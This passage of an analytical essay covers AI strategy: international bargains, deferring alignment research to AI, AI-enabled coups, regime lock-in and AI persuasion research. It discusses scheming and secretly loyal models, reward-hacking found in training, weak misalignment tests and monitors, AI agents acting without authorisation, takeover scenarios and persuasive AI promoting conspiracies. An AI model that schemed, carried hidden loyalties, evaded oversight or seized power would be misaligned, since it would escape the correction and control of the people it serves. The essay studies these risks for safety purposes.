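Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning and the winner takes everything. The agreement would instead guarantee that country 20% of all resources. Its expected share is the same either way, so its choice depends on how it feels about risk. A risk-averse country values each extra unit of resources less than the one before. If its utility from a share $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, then

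$$\text{agreement: } \sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.447, \qquad \text{race: } 0.2\times\sqrt{1}+0.8\times\sqrt{0}=0.2.$$

The country values the agreement more than twice as much as the race. A risk-neutral country, whose utility is $x$, gets a utility of 0.2 from each, so it is indifferent between them.

The favourite gains too. With the same square-root utility, a guaranteed 80% share is worth 0.894 to it, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. The weaker country would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, and the favourite would accept any above 64%, so they could agree on any split that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36%.

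This range shrinks as the result becomes clearer. If the weaker country's chance of winning is $p$, the width of the range is

$$1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p).$$

The range is 32 percentage points wide at $p$ = 20%, 9.5 points wide at 5%, and zero once everyone knows who has won. An aligned superintelligence could therefore arrive too late to find a deal that both sides want, however well it negotiates.

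The square root assumes fairly mild risk aversion. Economists measure risk aversion with an index of how quickly extra wealth loses its value, and the square root has an index of 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people's index is above 1, and that US government guidance assumes 1.4. Suppose a country with an index of 1.4 has a 20% chance of winning 99% of resources and would keep 1% if it lost. It would accept a guaranteed share of only about 1.6% instead.

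These indices describe how people value their own wealth, but governments in a race for superintelligence may behave differently. A leader who wants to settle as many star systems as possible might be nearly risk-neutral. One who mainly wants to be rid of a rival might care most about the last 20%, and so prefer the gamble. But even a risk-neutral country should prefer the agreement if the race is dangerous enough. For example, if there is a 10% chance that racing ruins both countries, the weaker country's expected share from the race falls from 20% to 18%.

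### What would hold the winner to the deal

The bargain is weakest after somebody wins. If the favourite builds superintelligence first, it can keep its promise and have 80%, or break it and have everything. With square-root utility, keeping the promise lowers its utility from 1 to 0.894 and brings it nothing in return, unless it cares about keeping its word or the other country can still harm it. The elite in the earlier model of revolt faced the same problem, because its promises stopped being credible once the threat had passed.

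MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such commitments credible is "very challenging" but that AI could help. AI might allow inspectors to check that a country is complying without revealing its other secrets, or enforce a treaty automatically. But the advances that make enforcement possible could also give one country a decisive lead. The enforcement system has to be running before that happens, in a form that the leading country can't switch off or retrain.

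The deal doesn't have to be perfectly secure, though. Suppose the weaker country would give up its own chance of winning for the promised 20%, and expects to get nothing if the winner cheats. With square-root utility, it should accept if it thinks the promise has at least a 45% chance of holding, whereas a risk-neutral country would need to be certain.

Physical leverage is probably a better basis for that confidence than the winner's goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. If the winner still needed its partners' chips to run its superintelligence, those partners could withhold the chips when it broke its word. They would lose this leverage once the winner could make its own chips, and the arrangement wouldn't by itself give China any leverage. Countries could also exchange benefits in stages, so that no country has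 to trust another with everything at once.

A domestic version of the bargain seems easier. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, and courts and elections already exist to support such an agreement. Once it's clear who would gain from weakening these institutions, those people will have a reason to resist new limits.

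### Changing the help itself

Early work can also change when AI help arrives, what form it takes and who gets it. For instance, researchers could collect good data on a specific problem or write precise questions for future AI systems to answer. Getting help even a few months sooner would matter a great deal if AI could design a new pathogen in March but couldn't design the defence until June. The work would have to speed up the defence in particular, because speeding up all AI would bring the pathogen forward too.

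Officials may also be unable or unwilling to use AI's help. Procurement and privacy rules already keep some British and American civil servants from easily using the best public models for sensitive work. Politicians often choose human advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, and might choose AI advisers the same way. Governments can change the procurement rules now, but getting politicians to want advice they dislike is harder.

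A superintelligent adviser to a president might flatter her and help her hide a scandal, or it might argue with her and suggest that she resign. Developers already make early versions of these choices when they write model specifications. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the resulting norms to carry over to superintelligent advisers, which would make the specifications one of the easier ways to influence later decisions. They also want as many people as possible to have access to such advice, without giving everyone dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

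### Sorting the challenges

For most of their challenges, MacAskill and Moorhouse say whether the problem can be left to aligned superintelligence, usually hedging with "could". In the table, "paper" marks placements they make, and "inferred" marks placements they don't state but that follow from their reasons.

| Challenge | Is it reasonable to defer? | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for drugs by hand | Mostly | Later AI will search far faster | Paper |
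| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should build expertise now | Paper |
| Technology that shapes human preferences | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should build expertise now | Paper |
| Hard questions in ethics, such as how to value future populations | Mostly | AI may reason about them better, if nobody makes an irreversible choice first | Inferred |
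| How to spend great wealth | Partly | Details can wait, but promises to share may need to come early | Inferred |
| AI takeover | No | It could happen before aligned superintelligence exists | Paper |
| Highly destructive technologies | No | Some weapons may arrive before the defences | Paper |
| Concentrated power | No | It may arrive early, and chances to prevent it may close | Paper |
| Epistemic disruption | No | It may arrive before AI can help to govern it | Paper |
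| New competitive pressures | No | Chances to limit them may close | Paper |
| Value lock-in | No | Chances to prevent it may close | Paper |
| Digital minds and space governance | No | Early rules may last | Paper |

The broad categories have some exceptions. Nanotechnology is potentially destructive, and preference-shaping technology could lock in values, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly defer both. Whether to wait therefore depends on when the specific technology or decision is likely to arrive. The timing estimates are judgments, so someone who expected nanotechnology within five years should move it down the table.

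### Handing alignment and strategy to AI advisers

Some researchers would defer much of the work on alignment too. They would hand it to AI systems about as capable as the best human experts rather than wait for superintelligence, which might already be misaligned. In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith treats this as an especially important use of AI labour and examines how it could fail.

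In a detailed proposal from the same year, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents instead of trying to align superintelligence directly, because weaker systems are easier to test. The agents would have to be more trustworthy than the people they replaced, and more capable in every way that mattered for the job. To check their ability, a developer could remove a year of AI safety research from the agents' training data and see whether they rediscovered the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to check, because agents might behave well only until they were in charge.

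Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, sets out what the first such systems would need:

- They must not be scheming, which means secretly working toward goals of their own while appearing cooperative.
- They must let an authorised group of people correct them or shut them down.
- They must do good work on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, such as the best overall strategy for handling AI risk.
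- They must reason well about uncertain subjects, and not talk one another into delusions over the equivalent of many years of work.

In this plan, the AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. People would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with space. Although the plan hands over so much, it tries to keep people's options open, so it agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse more than it first appears to.

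The hope is that AI systems that start out good enough would improve their own alignment and judgment, then build even better successors. If they do start out good enough, Redwood Research tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%, even with a lead over rivals of only a month or so. That figure is not an estimate of how likely a good enough start is. Redwood mostly assumes that others have already dealt with scheming. It warns that deferring to AI systems in a rush would carry huge risks, but still considers this probably the best option if people can't get more time.

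The lead that developers need also depends on how much extra work safety takes. Suppose it takes two months to build the next generation of AI. If keeping it trustworthy takes half as much work again, the developer needs one extra month. If it takes ten times as much, the developer needs 20 months, and a competitor may well overtake it. Redwood Research considers both possible.

### Whether anyone could check the work

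So far, the best evidence for automated alignment research concerns problems with clear tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each tried to fix one known fault in a model, such as deception or flattery. The agents reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general ability. Automating this work would be useful to a company, but the researchers chose these faults partly because public benchmarks could measure whether a fix worked.

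The hardest alignment questions have no such benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them was scheming. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so researchers have to study substitutes and judge how much the results mean. People make mistakes in this work too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs' mistakes to be harder to find.

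More AI reviewers might not solve this. If ten reviewers each have a hypothetical 20% chance of missing an error, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they are copies of one model and share the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20%. A huge amount of AI labour therefore needn't produce a proportionate amount of assurance.

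A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue or chip output and try again after a failure, whereas alignment research relies on fallible human judgment and a failure could be permanent. AI might therefore speed up capabilities research before it speeds up the alignment research needed to make it safe. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's help will grow along with the problem, as the argument for deferral usually assumes.

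*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when people should expect better results from letting an AI decide, given their uncertainty about it. It too gives reasons why full automation might be unwise, even with a very capable system. The analysis assumes that both the people and the AI are ideally rational. Real AI systems are harder to understand, so deciding whether to delegate broadly to them is even more difficult.

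### Handing over without deciding to

Companies may hand over much of this work before anyone has shown that the AI systems meet such requirements. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions. It finds that AI companies are close to handing over the research itself entirely. They are also quickly handing over review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

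AI has taken over less of the decision-making than of the other work. People still set the broad direction of research and approve major steps such as releasing a model. As the other work speeds up, human decisions take up a larger share of the total time. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If human decisions took up a tenth of a project's time, automating everything else could make the project at most ten times faster, so a company in a race would be tempted to automate the decisions as well. Pistillo and colleagues say companies expect to be able to run the entire process without people in 2027 or 2028.

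The alignment tests that AI advisers should pass before people rely on them aren't ready. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. That undermines the case for trusting AI advisers on the basis of good behavior in tests, though it doesn't show that better tests are impossible.

Even advisers that passed every test would have to answer to somebody. Redwood Research suggests they answer to a group of people or an official body that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. If the people in charge wanted to keep power for themselves, they could use their authority to change or shut down any adviser that objected.

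## Whether people could use AI to seize power first

Rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers gives governments a reason to serve people. It also protects against coups, because a coup may fail if enough of those people refuse illegal orders. A president who wanted to cancel an election, for example, would need soldiers to guard the closed polling stations. AI systems doing the soldiers' work would refuse only if their training had led them to.

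### The cooperation that rulers have needed

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the launch essay of OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team, Ball (2026) shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose their bargaining power even while elections continue. He considers concentrated power the largest and most serious kind of long-run risk, though the post gives his own views, not OpenAI's. Gradual disempowerment needs no plot and is slower than a coup would be.

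A plot is fragile when many people have to join it. If it needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that none of them does is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten, the chance is about 90%. In reality, many officers wait to see who is winning, so their decisions aren't independent, but ten people can still keep a secret much more easily than a thousand.

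AI soldiers would also be much more alike than human ones. Copies of one model all have the same training, so they would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. The outcome of a coup could then depend on a few training decisions engineers made years earlier.

### Three ways to stage an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar first discuss the most overt danger, that a head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that answer only to him. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI before depending on it, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that if one supplier's robots obeyed an illegal order, another's might not.

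A secret loyalty is harder to deal with, because the victims don't know about it. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve the company's customers. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a later version could end up running part of an army. Davidson and his colleagues propose audits for such loyalties. The auditors would need to see how developers trained a model, because good behaviour in tests would prove little.

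The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to superhuman AI help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gain power gradually, without needing a robot army at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if industry could expand fast enough, a leading AI company might build an army from scratch. The main safeguard is to share the most capable systems with several independent groups and give outsiders more oversight of AI developers. For example, a legislature with its own AI advisers would have a better chance of noticing what the executive branch was doing.

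Sharing these systems with everyone would bring back the danger of a small group designing a pandemic virus. The proposal is safer if a limited number of institutions that don't answer to one another get full access, and the public gets more restricted versions. Two institutions might still collude, though, and fifty would have trouble keeping the system secure. Merging all development into one project would make exclusive access even easier.

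### Amodei's list of suspects

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei names four tools that could help somebody seize or keep power: swarms of autonomous drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. He thinks AI might be able to read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

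He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. His next concerns, in order, are democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that it's awkward for him to include AI companies. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control data centres and frontier models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

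Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China. He also wants democracies to have the best AI for defence and intelligence. Both policies would suit Anthropic, which supplies American defence and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese developers, though this doesn't make them wrong. A bigger problem is that the lead he wants for democracies would make a coup inside one of them more dangerous, because no foreign country could match the new ruler. Amodei acknowledges this, comparing AI in a democracy's hands to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

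### Would people get there before AI systems?

The main reason to expect a human takeover first is that some people already have much of what they would need. A president commands an army, controls a budget and can give orders that sound lawful, so AI only has to replace the people who would refuse to obey. A misaligned AI system would start with none of this and would have to hide its aims from developers who could retrain it. Some people would also certainly take absolute power if they could, whereas it is still uncertain whether normal training will produce AI systems that would.

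Part of this claim is true almost by definition. One person seizing control of one country counts as a human takeover, and people have done that many times without AI, whereas an AI takeover means that humanity as a whole loses control. So it would be surprising if human takeover of a country didn't become possible first. It's much less clear that a person could take over the world before an AI system could. The person would have to defeat every other government, and an AI able to do this for someone might also be able to do it for itself.

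The timing also depends on the kind of coup. A coup using an army of robots requires factories, better robots and years of purchases that legislators could notice. A coup using exclusive access to a superhuman strategist requires only a data centre and could begin inside a company within weeks of a software breakthrough. This second kind could therefore come earliest because it needs the fewest visible preparations, although the plotters would have more left to do after getting the AI.

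Misaligned AI could also act first, or take advantage of a human attempt. A commenter under the forum post *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone staging such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use other people to control it. To use invented numbers, suppose there's a 20% chance that a general's AI systems secretly have goals of their own. Human officers might catch half of those cases in time, which would leave a 10% risk of AI takeover. If the general replaces the officers with AI to carry out his coup, the risk goes back up to 20%, and in the other 80% of cases, he rules. A coup attempt could therefore lead to a takeover by AI or by a human in a world that would otherwise have had neither.

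The same commenter noted that if an AI could take over a country and then handed power to the person who ordered the takeover, alignment would seem to be working. So human takeover is most likely to come first if alignment is fairly easy, and a plotter who thinks alignment is hard has a selfish reason not to attempt a coup.

There has been no publicly known AI-enabled coup. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without a human order, which shows that AI systems already take unauthorised action, but they didn't try to govern anything. On present evidence, people will probably be able to use AI to take over a single country before AI systems could do so on their own. It is unclear which could take over the world first.

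### Whether rivals could stop it

People who take this risk less seriously often reply that everyone else will have AI too. Drones can fight drones, and better hacking tools help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei accepts this, but says the defences will work only if the defenders' AI is comparably powerful. The risk then depends on whether a country or company that falls slightly behind can stay close to the leader.

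MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a toy model of this. Let an economy of size $E$ grow as $E(t)=e^{t^n}$, and let the leader be one unit of time ahead of a rival on the same curve. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

$$R(t)=e^{(t+1)^n-t^n}.$$

If $n=1$, growth is exponential, and the leader's economy is always about 2.7 times the size of the rival's. If $n=2$, growth keeps speeding up, and the ratio rises from about 20 at $t=1$ to nearly 150 at $t=2$, even though the rival is never more than one unit of time behind.

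So rivals protect fairly well against a takeover if AI progress is steady, but poorly if it keeps accelerating for a long time. The model leaves out everything a rival could do besides grow. A rival could copy the leader's methods, steal its AI models or join with other countries, and any of these would narrow the gap. It could also attack before the gap became too wide, which would stop the takeover but do terrible harm.

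Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with superior AI from conquering others. AI might help an attacker find hidden submarines, disable warning systems or influence the people who operate the weapons. He also thinks a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, without any moment when a nuclear response would obviously be appropriate. This second point seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on AI defeating a well-protected arsenal.

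A balance of power between countries wouldn't necessarily protect their citizens. Amodei compares the possible result to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a few great powers can't defeat one another but each controls its own population. Citizens would need AI of their own, or institutions that have AI and act in their interest.

### Whether institutions could stop it

Courts, legislatures, journalists and the army would all obstruct a coup in an established democracy. Their one large advantage over AI systems plotting in secret is that a government usually has to buy and install an automated army before anyone can misuse it. Legislators can attach conditions to the funding. Officers can refuse to give up control of a weapon before it works well enough to replace them, and judges can rule on early abuses while human police still enforce their rulings.

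These institutions work best against something sudden and clearly illegal, and less well when each step is lawful or nobody can see it. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record all conversations in public. This has mattered little because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of much of the population. In a later essay on policy, he points to a similar gap that lets American agencies buy data people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

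He proposes closing that gap and banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. This last proposal is unusual because it doesn't restrict any technology. It is meant to keep citizens and the state roughly equal as AI improves, which a law written for the models of 2026 might fail to do.

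### Which takeover would be worse

If reducing the risk of AI takeover meant accepting a higher risk of human takeover, or the reverse, it would matter how bad each outcome would be. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively leans toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers can watch a model much more closely during training and reward it for being honest and kind. He thought the models of early 2025 were already nicer and more patient than most people, so he expected a typical AI to meet human moral standards better than a typical human.

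But in either takeover, the new ruler would be a person or AI that had decided to seize power, not a typical one. If people know less about AI values than about human ones, this selection could make AIs worse rulers even if their values are better on average. In an invented example, human values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Higher is better, and any human or AI below −1 would take over. About 16% of each group falls below that line, but those humans average about −1.5, while those AIs average about −2.1.

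Davidson gives this argument and then partly rejects it. He thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's control. An AI takeover would mean that developers had failed to teach this restraint, but they might still have given the AI some decent goals. The future could then contain a good deal that people value.

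A person willing to seize a country is also more likely than average to be narcissistic or ruthless, and people can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI with strange goals might not be. Davidson expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, although a dictator who listened to AI advice might avoid the same mistakes. In the dictator's favour, most people enjoy friendship, games and love, and a ruler who already had everything would have fewer practical reasons to hurt anybody.

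The weakest part of the comparison is its reliance on the good behaviour of early models. Davidson warned that developers would increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which reward results rather than kindness. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which fits this warning and gives some reason to expect worse from an AI takeover than he did in January 2025. A commenter under the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier had reached the opposite conclusion, that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

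Comparing human takeover with AI takeover has little effect on many practical choices. Securing a model against theft, for example, helps prevent both. The comparison matters most for measures that reduce one risk but increase the other, such as training AI to obey its operator without exception. That might make AI takeover less likely, but it would remove the chance that an AI soldier refuses to join a coup. Someone who thinks human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover should still reject such training if it adds more than two percentage points of human takeover risk for every point of AI takeover risk it removes.

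### How a regime could last

Dictatorships have usually ended because a ruler died, supporters changed sides, another country invaded or people stopped believing in the cause. Lock-in means that particular values or rulers become very hard to displace, though not necessarily impossible. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. If technology cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, its chance of surviving a century rises to about 90%.

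MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to make such a reduction. A ruler can never be sure that human supporters will stay loyal, but he could save a copy of a loyal AI model and keep replacing his workforce with fresh copies. They compare the saved model to a scripture or a constitution, which people can copy unchanged for centuries. But people reinterpret such texts, whereas the model would come with its own interpretation.

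Surveillance would make it harder for opponents to organise. AI could search huge amounts of video and conversation for dissenters, and reliable lie detection would make even hiding an opinion dangerous. The same tools could uncover a bioterrorist or a group planning a coup, so a free country might have good reasons to build some of them. Who may search the records, and who can check those searches, would then matter as much as the technology.

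Technology might also change what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who alters his own mind so that he will never doubt his faith, and does the same to his children. A ruler could do this to a whole population, leaving fewer dissenters for surveillance to detect.

The last mechanism is binding commitment. Two countries could build their automated armies so that neither army can break a treaty. The earlier bargain between the US and China needed a commitment like this. But a treaty that nobody can break would stay in force even if both countries came to regret it, and a government could commit itself to terrible retaliation just as firmly. An agreement that expires after 20 years unless both countries renew it would avoid part of this problem, but it would give less protection to whichever country was weaker when it expired.

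Competition between countries has often limited how long a bad system could last. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways that competition could end. One country could become more powerful than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree on a world government to manage dangerous technology. A world government sounds much better, but its constitution, including any mistakes in it, might also last for an extremely long time.

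Saved copies of a model might still be less permanent than they look. A model trained for today's world could make bad decisions after fifty years of new inventions, and updating it would give somebody a chance to change its loyalties. The AI would also need instructions about whom to obey after the ruler's death, and heirs could fight over those instructions as they have over thrones. These problems make it doubtful that a regime would last for millions of years, but it could do immense harm in one century.

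### When an AI should refuse

Alignment would help a usurper whose AI soldiers obeyed him, but developers could use similar methods to train AI soldiers to refuse to arrest legislators. Copies of a model tend to act alike, so they could all refuse, leaving the usurper without even the few willing regiments he might have found in a human army.

A model specification would have to settle what happens when an order seems to conflict with the constitution. Let $p$ be the probability, in the AI's judgment, that the order is unconstitutional. Let $H$ be the harm from obeying an unconstitutional order, and $L$ the harm from refusing a lawful one. If it can only obey or refuse, refusing has the better expected result when

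$$p>\frac{L}{L+H}.$$

Wrongly obeying an order to detain opposition leaders might be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, so the AI should refuse if the chance that obeying is wrong is above 10%. Wrongly refusing an order to shoot down an incoming missile might be 19 times as bad as wrongly obeying it, so the AI should refuse only if that chance is above 95%. A single threshold for all orders would therefore work badly. Most orders also leave time to wait and ask a court before deciding.

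An AI that went beyond refusing a president's order and overthrew him because it judged him to be a usurper would itself be carrying out a takeover. If it was wrong about the law, it would have destroyed a legitimate government. It would be safer for the specification to tell the AI to refuse and report the order, but not to fight the person who gave it. The president could still have the model retrained or replaced with one that obeys, so the rules would also have to cover who may change the model, and no single official should be able to do it alone.

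Developers have started to write such limits down. Amodei describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as mostly high-level principles with a few absolute prohibitions. One of these forbids Claude to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, remain accountable to courts or elections, and are acting openly. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and not every specialised one, and an army would be a likely customer for a specialised model.

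These limits came under pressure in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

People can reasonably object to a private company deciding what an elected government may do with a tool it has bought. Yet the law might not forbid the uses that matter most, as the recorded conversations show. Buying from several suppliers protects a country from a secret loyalty in any one of them, but the dispute shows that it also lets a government take its business to whichever company sets the fewest limits. Limits that apply to every supplier would have to come from legislation.

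In his later essay, Amodei proposes that the law require autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to their commanders. A legal panel or the courts could control an off switch, developers could train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight, or both. A switch would work even if the training failed, but it would be an attractive target for an enemy, and a president could try to control it by appointing friendly judges. Amodei worries more that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

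Ball repeats James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, don't stop people who want power. He concludes that free societies need a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest, but he doubts that maximum decentralisation is the answer. A model specification has the same weakness as other written limits unless someone outside the company can check that the model follows it and act if it doesn't.

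The companies' internal arrangements only partly meet this need. Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. *That Untravell'd World*, Ball's post about joining OpenAI, says his team reports to the chief strategy officer. The team can recommend limits on concentrated power but would struggle to impose them on the executives it works for.

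## Whether AI will damage or improve public reasoning

Legal limits on a ruler or a company work only if enough people can tell when somebody breaks them. A court's finding that a president has spied on his opponents does little good unless voters and officials believe it. AI will change how people form such beliefs, for better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this epistemic disruption and expect its overall effect to be positive. They still list it as a grand challenge because people who reason badly will handle the other challenges badly too, and because the damage may come before AI can help governments deal with it.

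### Believing too much and believing too little

The most familiar danger is mass persuasion. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, perhaps ten billion dollars a year goes into propaganda and hundreds of billions into digital advertising, so there is plenty of money for AI that changes minds. Anyone could use AI to argue for a falsehood as well as a large team of skilled lawyers and lobbyists could.

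People might respond to persuasive AI by refusing to let any argument change their minds, which would lead them to reject true claims along with false ones. A government that distrusted clever AI arguments might ignore a sound AI warning about a new weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the biggest risk from AI's new ideas may be that society doesn't take the important ones seriously enough, because of stubbornness, inertia or vested interests.

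They also worry that AI could help someone search for ideologies as contagious as the false belief that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, which lasted for centuries.

But AI could improve public reasoning by checking facts and arguments quickly, making forecasts that anyone can compare with what happens, and advising governments on what their policies would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that most users will prefer honest models, so competition between developers should favour honesty.

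### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. In the average condition, the conversation moved their ratings 9.4 points further than a control group's. For GPT-4o, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

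There was little evidence for some common fears. Tailoring the argument to a person's politics, age or stated reasons added less than one point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive.

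Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small, freely available model was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the leading companies therefore won't be enough to keep persuasive AI away from propagandists.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives. Its four experiments tested their persuasion on 6,923 people. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Debaters who then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them were still less persuasive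 than it was.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

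These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

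The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, typically for 14 minutes in the political experiments. Ordinary voters can close the window and may never give a campaign that much attention. They may also trust a friend more than any chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside experiments. It cites an estimate that AI generated only around 1% of the content that social media users or platforms had flagged as misleading.

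### Conspiracy theories in both directions

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. This surprised many researchers, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would do little to change them.

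To find out why it worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans and removed possible causes one at a time. The effect survived when the AI said it was trying to change the person's mind, when it wrote half as much, and when it was told to inform rather than persuade. A single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect. The effect clearly weakened only when the researchers took away facts and reasoning, though the experiments could have missed smaller differences between the other versions.

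*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so they weren't simply deferring to a machine.

But AI can use the same method to spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and had AI argue for or against it. The table compares their results for standard GPT-4o with the results that *Just the Facts* reports for believers.

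| Participants | What the AI did | Average change in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | Argued against the theory | −10.9 and −14.6 in two experiments |
| Believers | Argued against it without facts or reasoning | −3.8 |
| Believers | Discussed an unrelated topic | −1.4 |
| Unsure | Argued against the theory | −12.9 |
| Unsure | Argued for the theory | +11.9 |
| Unsure | Argued against it, with instructions to be accurate | −11.0 |
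| Unsure | Argued for it, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 |

Facts change people's minds even when they are invented. The AI was not clearly better at persuading people of true claims than false ones until the experimenters added a line to its instructions that favored the truth. Even then, belief in the false claims rose a little, since an AI can mislead by selecting true facts.

Some findings give reason for optimism. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The AI's arguments against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote about it, while its arguments for one had little effect on the posts. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, although standard GPT-4o had nearly always agreed to.

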